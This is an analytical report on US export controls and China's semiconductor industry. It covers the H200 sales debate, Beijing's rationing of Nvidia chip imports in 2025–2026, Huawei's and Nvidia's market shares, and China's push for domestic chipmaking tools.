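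IFP offers little direct evidence on investment. Its main figure is a forecast 2.75-fold rise in SMIC's output of Ascend dies, which SemiAnalysis published in September 2025, when Nvidia could not sell the H200 in China. The forecast suggests that SMIC would expand without competition from the H200, but it isn't evidence that SMIC would expand as fast if the H200 were on sale.

Other analysts reached the same conclusion as IFP. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) wrote that access to American chips "will not meaningfully diminish" Beijing's efforts. Patel and colleagues thought foreign chips would only provide a buffer until Chinese production could meet demand. Both rely on Beijing's long-standing policy, which is good evidence that the government would keep pursuing self-sufficiency but weaker evidence of how much private companies would invest in Chinese chips. Oppo closed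 its chip subsidiary while it could still buy from Qualcomm, which shows that companies' choices can differ from Beijing's.

### The case for taking Huawei's revenue

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the opposing case the same month in a commentary, *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. ITIF argues that H200 exports would divert money from Chinese competitors to American companies, pay for research into the next generation of chips and keep leading Chinese AI companies on American technology. When Nvidia cannot sell in China, its Chinese rivals have the market to themselves, and buyers who prefer American chips help pay for local substitutes.

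The scarcity argument answers the first point well for 2026. At the reported price, the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered would have cost about $54 billion, more than four times Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips, so the buyers evidently had far more to spend than Huawei could absorb. As long as Huawei sells every chip it can make, it could not have earned most of what they spend on Nvidia's chips that year. Nvidia's sales could still hurt Huawei by lowering its prices and reducing its orders for later years.

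ITIF disputes that there is a shortage. It says China has about a quarter of the world's data centre capacity, compared with 44 percent for the United States, and currently has more computing capacity than it needs. In the formula, a surplus would make D much lower, and even modest imports could displace Chinese chips.

But ITIF also says that Chinese companies' demand for H200s is strong. Both statements can be true if much of the spare capacity is too weak, badly located or hard to use for the companies that want H200s. China could then have a shortage of good chips despite a surplus of poor ones, which the formula's single D can't represent. This matters because Huawei's orders for 2026 came from firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, the kind of customer most likely to prefer an H200.

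Beijing's refusal of American chips is better evidence for ITIF's side. ITIF takes the refusal of the H20 as a sign that the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted". Sacks had hoped the H200 would take market share from Huawei, and he thought the Chinese government had "figured that out" and was refusing the chip for that reason, according to TTNews. Chinese officials presumably know more about Huawei's capacity than any American analyst. If imports posed no threat to domestic makers, keeping them out would deprive Chinese AI companies of chips with no benefit.

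The simplest explanation that fits both the shortage and the restrictions is that Beijing was protecting orders for chips Huawei had yet to make, though officials may have had other reasons, such as security or a wish to bargain for better chips. In October, the Institute for Progress predicted that the restrictions would be brief or would shrink if Beijing cared about keeping up in AI, but Beijing's resistance to the H200 in 2026 did not fit that prediction.

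ITIF also thinks that critics of the sales overstate the importance of the H200's lead over the 910C. Huawei competes by linking many weaker chips into one system, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which contains 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 Blackwells. Linking chips helps a customer who needs one powerful system but doesn't relieve a national shortage, because Huawei gets its result by using more than five times as many chips, as Moolenaar's letter points out.

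The claim that sales would fund American research depends on where the H200s come from. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025, and the Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that exporting existing stock at current prices would leave American customers with fewer chips. At $27,000 each, the 700,000 chips would bring in about $19 billion. Washington's 25 percent fee would reduce that to about $14 billion, less than a tenth of the roughly $155 billion that the Institute for Progress had projected for Nvidia's data centre chip revenue in its 2026 financial year.

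Newly made H200s, however, compete with better chips for scarce memory and factory time. The Institute for Progress calculated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, since an H200 needs six stacks of memory and a B200 needs eight of the same kind. The H200s would bring in $2.7 billion before the fee. The delayed B200s would have brought in $3.4 billion at the average Blackwell price of about $46,000 that the institute used in October. The estimated delay is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory suppliers cannot increase production at all. But if supply is nearly that tight, new sales to China would leave Nvidia with less money for research in the short run.

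ITIF also objected to the fee, and IFP's price comparison partly supports the objection. To earn the same amount after a 25 percent fee, Nvidia would have to charge a third more. An H200 would then offer about 13 percent less processing power per dollar than a 910C, and almost the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Buyers might still choose the H200 for its better software or because they could not get enough Ascends. But a fee that removed the H200's price advantage made little sense if the purpose was to win customers from Huawei.

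### Who uses Huawei's chips

The formula counts a chip in a provincial government's data centre the same as a chip at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, even though their learning effects are very different. IFP raises this problem in footnote 19. If Beijing uses mandates to find buyers for Huawei's chips, many will go to state-backed users, who are less able than DeepSeek to help improve Huawei's software. A complete American ban could encourage Beijing to give the chips to DeepSeek instead, which IFP calls plausible. IFP's argument about mandates is therefore stronger for Huawei's revenue than for Huawei's software.

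IFP replies that export controls may already be "past the point of no return". Beijing pushed DeepSeek to work with Huawei even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips and could rent newer ones, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. On this view, Chinese AI companies will help Huawei with its software whether they want to or not, so selling them H200s changes little.

That incident shows that Beijing can make a company try Huawei's chips, but not that the company will keep using them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training run still failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A company with no Nvidia chips to return to would have had more reason to keep working on the problem.

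IFP's more important reply is that better software would be of little use while Huawei cannot make enough chips. That is true of China's total computing power in the short run. But once DeepSeek's engineers have helped Huawei fix a software fault, every later chip that runs the same software can benefit. A chip shortage in 2026 delays most of that benefit until Huawei can make more chips. The shortage may also keep engineers from finding certain faults that appear only in large clusters, which are hard to build without enough chips.

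In *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China's AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025), the market research firm Counterpoint Research expected Chinese companies to train models on H200s and use domestic chips for inference, where the volumes are larger. Huawei would still get plenty of orders under this arrangement, but it would lose training customers to Nvidia. Those customers are the most useful to Huawei because training is where its software most needs to improve.

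Counterpoint also argues that legal H200 sales would push Chinese chipmakers to improve by giving them a real product to compete against. This benefit seems minor, since Chinese companies had already used Nvidia's H800 and smuggled other Hopper chips. Epoch AI gives more weight to the opposite process, in which export controls push demanding work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, the work exposes faults, and fixing them improves the software and attracts more users. It found that this process was only beginning in 2026 and that Chinese AI companies still chose Nvidia when they could. H200 sales could therefore make Huawei's software improve more slowly, even in a year when Huawei sold every chip it made.

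## The H200: approved by Washington, held back by Beijing, 2025–2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, provided the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Chinese chipmakers had roughly caught up with the H20 but had nothing as good as the H200. Sacks hoped the chip would take market share from Huawei, while the Institute for Progress thought it would mostly add to China's supply. Both expected Chinese companies to buy it in large numbers. Over the next eleven months, very few H200s reached mainland China.

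### From approval to the last shipment

Beijing at first responded more warmly to the H200 than it had to the H20. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy*, a newsletter article on the debate inside China, contrasts the two responses. In July 2025, when asked about the H20, the Commerce Ministry told Washington to "abandon zero-sum thinking". In December, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said only that China favoured mutually beneficial cooperation. China's planning agency and industry ministry also called in Alibaba and other large companies to ask how many H200s they needed.

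Within a month, officials had asked some of these companies to halt their orders, according to a report in The Information cited in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). Beijing was then expected to instruct them to buy Chinese AI chips. That week, Huang said that Chinese demand was "very high" and that he took the purchase orders as a sign of Beijing's approval. He was partly right, because Beijing let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 H200s in January, according to MERICS.

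Washington caused some of the delay that followed. It had moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January, but further security reviews then held up exports. In late February Nvidia said it had US approval for only small amounts and did not know whether China would let them in, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*. By mid-March Nvidia had licences for "many customers" and was restarting production.

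By May the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent could buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If the other eight had the same limit, the ten companies could buy up to a million in total, which matches the Institute for Progress's upper estimate of what the January rule would permit. After these approvals, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales.

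In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, said deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips.

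| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Reported Chinese orders by January 2026 | More than 2 million |
| US licences, if all ten companies could buy 100,000 | 1 million |
| Orders Beijing approved in January | About 400,000 |
| Beijing's reported limit in July | Possibly below 200,000 |
| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | About 20,000 |

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. The same day, Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee export controls. Huang had resigned the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of the company's sales to China.

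Nvidia was giving up little revenue. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion it reported for its whole data centre business. To make those sales, it had to deal with two governments, either of which could stop a shipment.

### How many H200s did China get?

Eleven days before Kress spoke, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports to the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the number to two unnamed people. Nvidia did not comment.

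Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion suggests that it sold far fewer than 600,000 H200s to China that quarter. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, that amount would buy about 89,000, or about 119,000 if Nvidia recorded the revenue after paying the 25 percent fee. If it had sold all 600,000, it would have received only $4,000 for each. Nvidia is very unlikely to have sold most of them in earlier quarters either, because as late as mid-July Kessler was describing deliveries as very limited.

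So if the 600,000 chips exist, Nvidia had probably not recorded most of them as sales to China, most likely because it still owned them. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers, according to *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. Some of the chips may instead have belonged to server makers, whose purchases Nvidia could have recorded under another country.

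The U.S. tariff is a reason to doubt that all the chips were in Hong Kong. Nvidia sent H200s bound for China through the United States so that the government could charge a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On 600,000 chips at $27,000 each, the tariff would have been about $4 billion, a lot to pay on goods that customers could not yet import. It is believable that half a million or more chips were waiting for Chinese buyers, but their location is less certain.

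Far fewer H200s reached the mainland. One of Reuters' sources said that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, or a few tens of thousands in total, and intermediaries brought in small quantities by indirect routes. Nvidia probably sold nearer 90,000, so some of the chips that Chinese companies had paid for must also have stayed outside the mainland.

### How Beijing rationed the chips

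Beijing never published a rule on the H200. According to Geopolitechs, officials planned from the start to use "window guidance", or informal instructions to particular companies. This let them change the limit without announcing it. They could also treat ByteDance differently from a provincial cloud company, and they did.

According to Geopolitechs, Beijing's thinking in December was that H200 purchases must not undermine the long-term goal of self-sufficiency and could only be a temporary way to ease the shortage of advanced chips for training. Officials were also considering a quota that would tie the number of H200s a company could buy to the number of Chinese chips it bought and used.

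The July opening followed the same reasoning. Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, and Beijing wanted them to use the H200s for training and give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer* (Feng, 2026) called this arrangement a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the training bottleneck while domestic makers caught up. After a company had satisfied the officials, the planning agency still had to approve the purchase.

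These conditions came close to testing whether each imported chip would add to China's computing power or displace a domestic chip. Chinese chips were good enough for much inference, so H200s used for inference could have cost Huawei orders. Chinese chips were much weaker for training the largest models, so an H200 used for training was more likely to do work that no Huawei Ascend chip would have done. These are roughly the rules a government would have chosen if it wanted the computing power without reducing domestic chipmakers' revenue.

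The conditions did less to counter the learning effect, because Beijing was letting China's best AI companies train their models on Nvidia's chips. The small quantities limited the harm to Huawei, but officials seem to have accepted some of it in order to help Chinese AI.

Beijing told companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, but allowed them to use the chips in Hong Kong. The rule was reportedly meant to support Chinese chipmakers, yet an H200 that ByteDance runs in Hong Kong can do the same job as one in Guangdong, so Huawei could lose the same order. The rule makes more sense as protection for Huawei if hardly anyone could run the chips in Hong Kong, which seems to have been the case. The city lacked the data centres and power for large numbers of them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 could need about 420 megawatts before cooling.

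Security may also have been part of the reason. Xiang Ligang, a well-known Chinese commentator on telecoms, argued in December that American politicians had talked of using Nvidia chips to monitor their users, and that Washington could ban sales soon after approving them. Keeping the hardware off the mainland would reduce the risk of monitoring. But fear of back doors does not explain why Beijing would let DeepSeek and ByteDance train their most valuable models on H200s while steering routine inference to Huawei.

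Beijing may also have been holding out for something better, as Miller had suggested during the H20 dispute. That could explain a short refusal, but it is a weaker explanation for why Beijing eventually let in only small batches and asked each buyer to justify choosing the H200 over a Chinese chip.

### The argument inside China

Commentators in China disagreed about the H200 along much the same lines as Americans did. Hu Xijin, a prominent media figure, called the offer a "strategy in plain sight". He thought Washington wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent and to weaken China's motivation and urgency in making its own chips, which is almost exactly the urgency effect. Hu was open to some purchases, but he wanted each one to speed up China's own technological progress.

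Engineers and buyers worried more about which chips they could get. A representative of a Chinese cloud company told Caixin, in an interview summarised by Geopolitechs, that domestic chips were only as good as the H20 and that the H200 was undoubtedly the best commercial option. He expected companies to buy both domestic and Nvidia chips. He rejected the idea that Nvidia's software would lock them in, because China had once imported all its computers and later learned to make them.

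A semiconductor consultant told Caixin that the H200 would take little business from Chinese chipmakers at first, because they and Nvidia sold mostly to different customers. Huawei shipped between 500,000 and a million Ascend chips a year, he said, but most went to a government-driven market for replacing foreign technology. Internet companies bought few of them, and no cloud provider treated a domestic chip as its main choice, while Nvidia sold mostly to cloud providers. In the long term, he said, the H200 could deepen reliance on Nvidia's software.

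If the consultant was right, a mandate could bring Huawei plenty of government orders, but Huawei would have to win internet companies to grow much beyond that. It began to win them in 2026, when its orders for the year included some from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which had ordered H200s and could not get them. Better Ascend chips and rising demand probably helped, but these orders are the clearest sign in the episode that keeping Nvidia out brought Huawei customers it had struggled to win while Nvidia was available.

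### Market shares in the first half of 2026

The table uses the research firm IDC's counts of the AI chips each maker ships in China. The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and those for January to June 2026 come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). TechNode gives only market shares for the smaller makers, so the numbers marked "about" in their rows are calculated from those shares.

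| Maker | 2025 | January–June 2026 | Share, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | – | about 60,000 | 3% |
| All makers | about 4 million | about 2 million | 100% |

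Nvidia's shipments were 44 percent lower than a year earlier, so they had fallen from about 1.2 million chips. Huawei's had risen from a little over 300,000. Huawei's increase offset at most about half of Nvidia's decrease by number of chips. The share offset in computing power may have been higher or lower, depending on which Nvidia chips accounted for the decrease.

Huawei's growth also began before the H200 dispute. If it shipped 812,000 chips in 2025, with a little over 300,000 in the first half, it shipped about 500,000 in the second half. The figure for early 2026 is only about 12 to 15 percent higher. The large jump came in late 2025, after Beijing had told companies to stop buying the H20, but Huawei also still had foreign memory and TSMC dies to use at that time. A shortage of parts could easily explain why growth then slowed while customers wanted more chips.

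Smaller makers did well too. Moore Threads, which designs graphics processors, had revenue of 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, up 147 percent and more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Its gross profit rose by only 104 percent, so its gross margin fell from about 69 to 57 percent. Even with less competition from Nvidia, it evidently could not raise prices enough to maintain its margin.

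### Was Nvidia's share 34 percent or zero?

Huang had put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. He told the Associated Press, less categorically, that export controls had effectively shut the company out, according to MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*. A share of zero is inconsistent with shipping 678,000 chips in six months.

The two figures probably cover different things. Huang was talking about the data-centre AI chips that Nvidia itself sells to Chinese customers. On that definition he was nearly right for early 2026. In February Nvidia told investors it assumed no such revenue from China in the next quarter, and it assumed the same in its May and August forecasts. These were forecasts, not records of sales, and the August one turned out to be $2.4 billion too low. But the deliveries that made it wrong began only in the summer, after the period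 IDC covered.

IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34 percent, or whether the figure included the B200 and B300, advanced chips that Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell in China, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The figures for 2025 suggest that IDC counted much more than Nvidia's licensed sales. Subtracting the first half from the yearly total leaves about a million Nvidia chips for the second half of 2025, when the company sold only about $60 million of H20s under its new licences.

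These may have been cheaper graphics cards that Chinese companies could buy without a special licence and put into servers. Server makers may also have been using up H20s they had imported before the April 2025 block, though this becomes less likely as time passes. Some could also have been smuggled, and the Institute for Progress had expected large-scale smuggling.

Chinese makers were therefore still competing with Nvidia, the largest single supplier, during the months when its official sales were close to zero. Any comparison that treats early 2026 as a period without foreign chips will underestimate how much business Chinese makers could have won if Nvidia had actually left the market.

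It also matters which chips made up the 678,000. If most were graphics cards, Nvidia was competing with Huawei mainly for inference, the work Beijing wanted to reserve for Chinese chips. If many were smuggled Blackwells, the strongest AI companies still had better chips than Huawei's.

Bernstein had forecast that Nvidia's share would drop from 40 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in 2026. IDC had put Nvidia's 2025 share at 55 percent, so the two firms were measuring the market differently, and Bernstein's forecast can't be compared directly with IDC's later figure of 34 percent.

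### Signs of unmet demand

High H200 prices are evidence against the claim in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) that the chips came too late for Nvidia because Chinese ones had already cornered the market. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to a person quoted by AsiaOne. That is roughly $110,000 per H200, including its share of the server, compared with the $27,000 Nvidia reportedly charged for the chip alone.

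One person's account of an unofficial market is weak evidence. Higher memory prices also raised the cost of all servers in 2026, but they can hardly explain a tripling by themselves. Someone in China was willing to pay several times Nvidia's price for a chip launched two years earlier, while hundreds of thousands of them were apparently awaiting import approval. Servers with newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

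Xiang had said in December that China had no shortage of chips and that some of its computing centres were underused. The price of H200s suggests that the chips leading AI companies wanted were scarce, despite Xiang's claim and a similar one from ITIF.

Chinese companies were also willing to buy weaker Nvidia products in large numbers. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export limits. At list prices the orders came to over $35 billion, almost three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026.

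These orders could do more to displace Chinese chips than the H200 did. Three million cards is about one and a half times the number of AI chips that all makers together shipped in China in the first half of the year. A weaker card is probably more useful for inference than for training the largest models, and inference is where Chinese makers have the most business to lose. However, the cards may not be delivered. In 2025 Beijing made companies cancel their orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. It would have a stronger reason to do so again for an order this large, unless it thought Chinese makers could not supply enough chips for inference.

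### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import H200s can rent them, or better chips, in another country. An engineer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia, for example. Renting takes demanding users away from Huawei's software just as importing does. Huawei may also lose some orders, though fewer where the renter could not have done the same work on Ascend chips.

On 16 November, the day before Nvidia announced the end of its shipments, Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of computing capacity in overseas data centres, which Beijing's limits on H200 imports did not cover. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the new rule requires licences in certain cases where overseas data centres provide substantial computing capacity to companies based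 in China and other restricted places. The rule also adds licence requirements for certain advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Xiang said that chipmakers and data centre operators might now have to check who ultimately uses their computing power.

China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to Washington cutting Chinese companies off from rented Nvidia chips, and said the American approach undermined market rules. At the same time, Beijing was keeping H200s out of those companies' data centres. The ministry objects to most American controls, so the statement is weak evidence of its priorities. Still, the two positions are compatible if officials care mainly about which chips go into mainland data centres. Rented chips help Chinese AI companies and leave the mainland market to Huawei, at least for the work Huawei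 can do.

The rule and the end of H200 shipments both reduce foreign supply from late 2026. If foreign sales had been holding Chinese chipmakers back, those companies should now gain orders and better users. The effect will be hard to isolate, because in the same month the United States also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. Enflame, for example, may attract more customers just as it loses the means to have its chips made.

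### Checking the forecasts of 2025

Some of the disagreement in late 2025 was about how many chips Huawei could make, and IDC's figures partly settle that question. Patel and colleagues had expected 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, close to IDC's figure of 812,000. They had expected at most 300,000 in all of 2026, but Huawei shipped almost twice that many in the first half of the year.

If Huawei kept shipping at the same pace, its total for the year would be about 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, so the Institute for Progress's range of roughly 310,000 to 800,000 also looks low. The gap is smaller in computing power than in number of chips, because Huawei fitted slower memory to many of them. The estimate of "a few million" that reportedly influenced the White House was too high. Huawei therefore had more sales to lose than the Institute for Progress had thought, but far fewer than the administration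 had believed.

Forecasts of Beijing's behaviour had mixed results. The Institute for Progress was right that selling the H200 would not persuade China to stop replacing foreign chips, and Beijing kept steering companies towards domestic ones throughout. Phillips-Robins correctly predicted that Beijing would use foreign chips to fill gaps. Counterpoint's division of labour, with Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference, became official guidance in July. Xiang's December prediction that China would respond coldly and perhaps allow a tiny amount of imports was closer to the outcome than any of the American forecasts.

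The Institute for Progress predicted less accurately how long the restrictions would last. Beijing eased them after about six months, but only enough to let in a small fraction of the chips companies had ordered. Beijing evidently cared about keeping up in AI, since it made an exception for training, but it was willing to accept much slower growth in computing power to protect another interest.

Nobody observed the effect of large sales. IDC's data end in June, before the H200s arrived in any number. Even in the following quarter, the roughly 89,000 chips that Nvidia may have sold had the processing power of about 117,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Huawei was shipping an average of 286,000 chips a quarter. Sales of that size might have affected some orders, but not all of the chips went into Chinese data centres, and Huawei had no stock to spare. By the earlier formula, imports would also have had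 to be far larger to start cutting Chinese makers' sales.

We would also have learned little more from a longer period of rationed sales, because Beijing was choosing which chips to admit according to whether a Chinese chip could do the job. If Huawei lost few orders to imports, the reason could be that H200s do it little harm, or that officials kept out the H200s that would have harmed it. The administration's plan to take market share from Huawei depended on Chinese companies being free to choose Nvidia. Rationing let China accept the chips that helped its AI companies most and refuse many of those most likely to hurt its chipmakers.

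Beijing kept H200s out to protect its chipmakers, even though this left companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek short of chips for training and pushed buyers towards an unofficial market where prices had tripled. Officials may be wrong about the harm from imports, or too ready to listen to Huawei, but they acted as if imports were a real threat to domestic chipmakers.

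## Chipmaking tools: foreign machines on sale, domestic machines required

Beijing has been much more welcoming to foreign chipmaking tools than to the H200. In 2025 Chinese chip factories still spent most of their equipment money on foreign machines. The government allowed this but told them to buy more Chinese machines.

A foreign chipmaking tool does less harm to Chinese suppliers than a foreign AI chip does. A chip factory needs hundreds of machines of many kinds and cannot run if one kind is missing. When SMIC buys a lithography machine from ASML, it also needs machines for etching, deposition and cleaning, and it may buy some of those from Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC. A foreign tool can therefore take an order from one Chinese toolmaker while creating orders for several others, and it lets a Chinese factory make more chips.

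### Foreign sales held up while Chinese toolmakers grew

China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2025, more than any other market, according to figures from the industry association SEMI in Yicai's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026). Foreign toolmakers had expected to lose more of this business than they did. In July 2025 ASML forecast that China would provide about 25 percent of its revenue that year, but the share was 33 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, make up much of ASML's sales in China. ASML's *Financial performance*, from its 2025 annual report, calls that business "stronger than anticipated".

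It is less clear how ASML's 2025 sales to China compare with 2024. Caixin Global puts China's share of ASML's 2024 sales at 36 percent and Tom's Hardware puts it at 41 percent, probably because the first figure includes servicing and the second covers only machines. If the 33 percent for 2025 is a share of all revenue, sales to China rose from about €10.2 billion to €10.8 billion. If it is a share of machine sales, they fell from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion. The second reading is more likely because Tom's Hardware reports a fall. Either way, ASML was selling China a great deal of equipment, though not its best machines.

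TrendForce reported that Applied Materials, an American maker of deposition and etching machines, expected Chinese spending on tools to fall in 2026, partly because of tighter American controls. Applied Materials (2026) reported sales in China of $2.51 billion in the quarter to July 2026, little changed from $2.55 billion a year earlier. China's share of its revenue fell from 35 to 28 percent because customers elsewhere were buying much more. That share had peaked at 45 percent around the end of 2023, according to Asianet Newsable. Chinese factories were probably stocking up at the time, before further controls.

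Chinese toolmakers gained market share in the same years. They supplied about 35 percent of the tools installed at Chinese factories in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). The research firm ijiwei found that they received only about 23 percent of the money Chinese companies spent on new tools, as *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reported. If both figures cover the same purchases, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

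The 35 percent is described as a share of all the machines already in the factories, which is hard to believe. Even if half the machines added in 2025 were Chinese, the total number would have had to grow by two thirds that year to raise the Chinese share by ten points. The figure is more likely a share of the machines installed during the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML: China's share of sales | 36% or 41% | 33% | – |
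| Applied Materials: sales in China, quarter to July | – | $2.55 billion | $2.51 billion |
| Chinese share of tools installed | about 25% | about 35% | – |
| Chinese share of spending on tools | – | about 23% | – |

By the same measure, South Korean toolmakers supply only about 20 percent of the machines in South Korea, home of the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. A country can evidently make a lot of chips without making most of its own tools, if it can rely on foreign suppliers.

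Nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Naura's revenue grew by 25 percent (Li, 2026, *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*). Its growth dropped to 1.3 percent in the third quarter, though apparently not for lack of orders. Naura blamed shortages of some materials for pressure on deliveries. AMEC had more than 18 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) of orders in hand, with deliveries of some machines booked into the first half of 2027. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) describes record orders and scarce parts across the industry.

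Like Huawei, Chinese toolmakers therefore have more orders than they can fill, so a foreign rival that sells one more machine this year probably takes little business from them. But they still face pressure on price. Naura's gross margin fell from 41.4 to 39.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026, partly because it gave some large customers discounts to gain market share. A company with a full order book would not normally do that, so Naura evidently still had to compete for its biggest buyers, against either foreign or Chinese toolmakers.

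Their profits are a poor guide to how well they are doing. AMEC's net profit more than tripled in those nine months, but it made about 1.9 billion yuan from its shareholdings in other companies, up from about 350 million a year earlier.

### The 50 percent rule

On 30 December 2025 Reuters reported that China was requiring chipmakers to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment when they add capacity. Daily Sabah carried the story as *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Beijing has not published the rule, but three people told Reuters that companies seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must prove through their procurement tenders that they will meet it, according to GDN Online. Officials had been telling companies this "in recent months", and SiliconANGLE's *China targets semiconductor self-sufficiency with ‘50% rule’ imposed on local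 chipmakers* (2025) dates the rule to earlier in 2025. The many other accounts repeat the Reuters story, so they do not confirm it independently.

Officials would like the domestic share to be much higher than 50 percent and eventually want plants to use only domestic equipment, according to a Reuters source quoted in *'Whole Nation' approach*. They normally reject applications below the threshold but can make exceptions, and they give more leeway to advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are scarcer, according to Infrastructure Brief. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* reports that Chinese companies cannot make enough lithography machines for every factory to comply.

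SMIC makes Ascend dies on its most advanced lines, where a waiver is most likely, so the mandate is probably weakest for the factories that matter most to AI chips. Beijing treated the H200 similarly, allowing it in for training because Chinese chips were not good enough for that work. In both cases officials protected Chinese suppliers that had a usable product and allowed imports to fill the gaps.

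"Half their equipment" could mean half the machines or half the money. Chinese tools were well short of half by either measure in 2025, but a requirement based on the number of machines would be much easier to meet. A factory could buy many cheap Chinese machines for simple jobs and still spend most of its budget abroad.

The mandate can explain only part of the ten-point rise in 2025. One Chinese toolmaker, Piotech, usually delivers a machine three to six months after the order, so factories must have ordered many of the tools installed that year before officials began enforcing the rule. They already had reason to buy Chinese tools because they feared another American cut-off. A reported worldwide shortage would also have led some factories to buy whatever tools were available.

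### Do foreign tools remove the motive to replace them?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese lithography companies were no competitive threat because they had made little notable progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The lack of motivation he described sounds like the urgency effect, since Chinese factories can still buy many of ASML's machines. But Fouquet had an interest in reassuring investors that ASML has no serious rival in China.

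The Chinese government still wants domestic chipmaking tools. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind, which print through a thin layer of water to produce finer patterns. Chinese factories had bought such machines from ASML for years, although controls announced in October 2023 restricted the better models.

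Chinese toolmakers have gained most in etching, deposition and cleaning, where foreign machines remained widely available but the technology is easier to master. They have made less progress in EUV lithography, even though no Chinese factory has received an EUV machine. Epoch AI expects no Chinese advanced lithography machines before about 2030. Technical difficulty therefore seems to matter more than foreign competition, as it did for Chinese chips before 2018.

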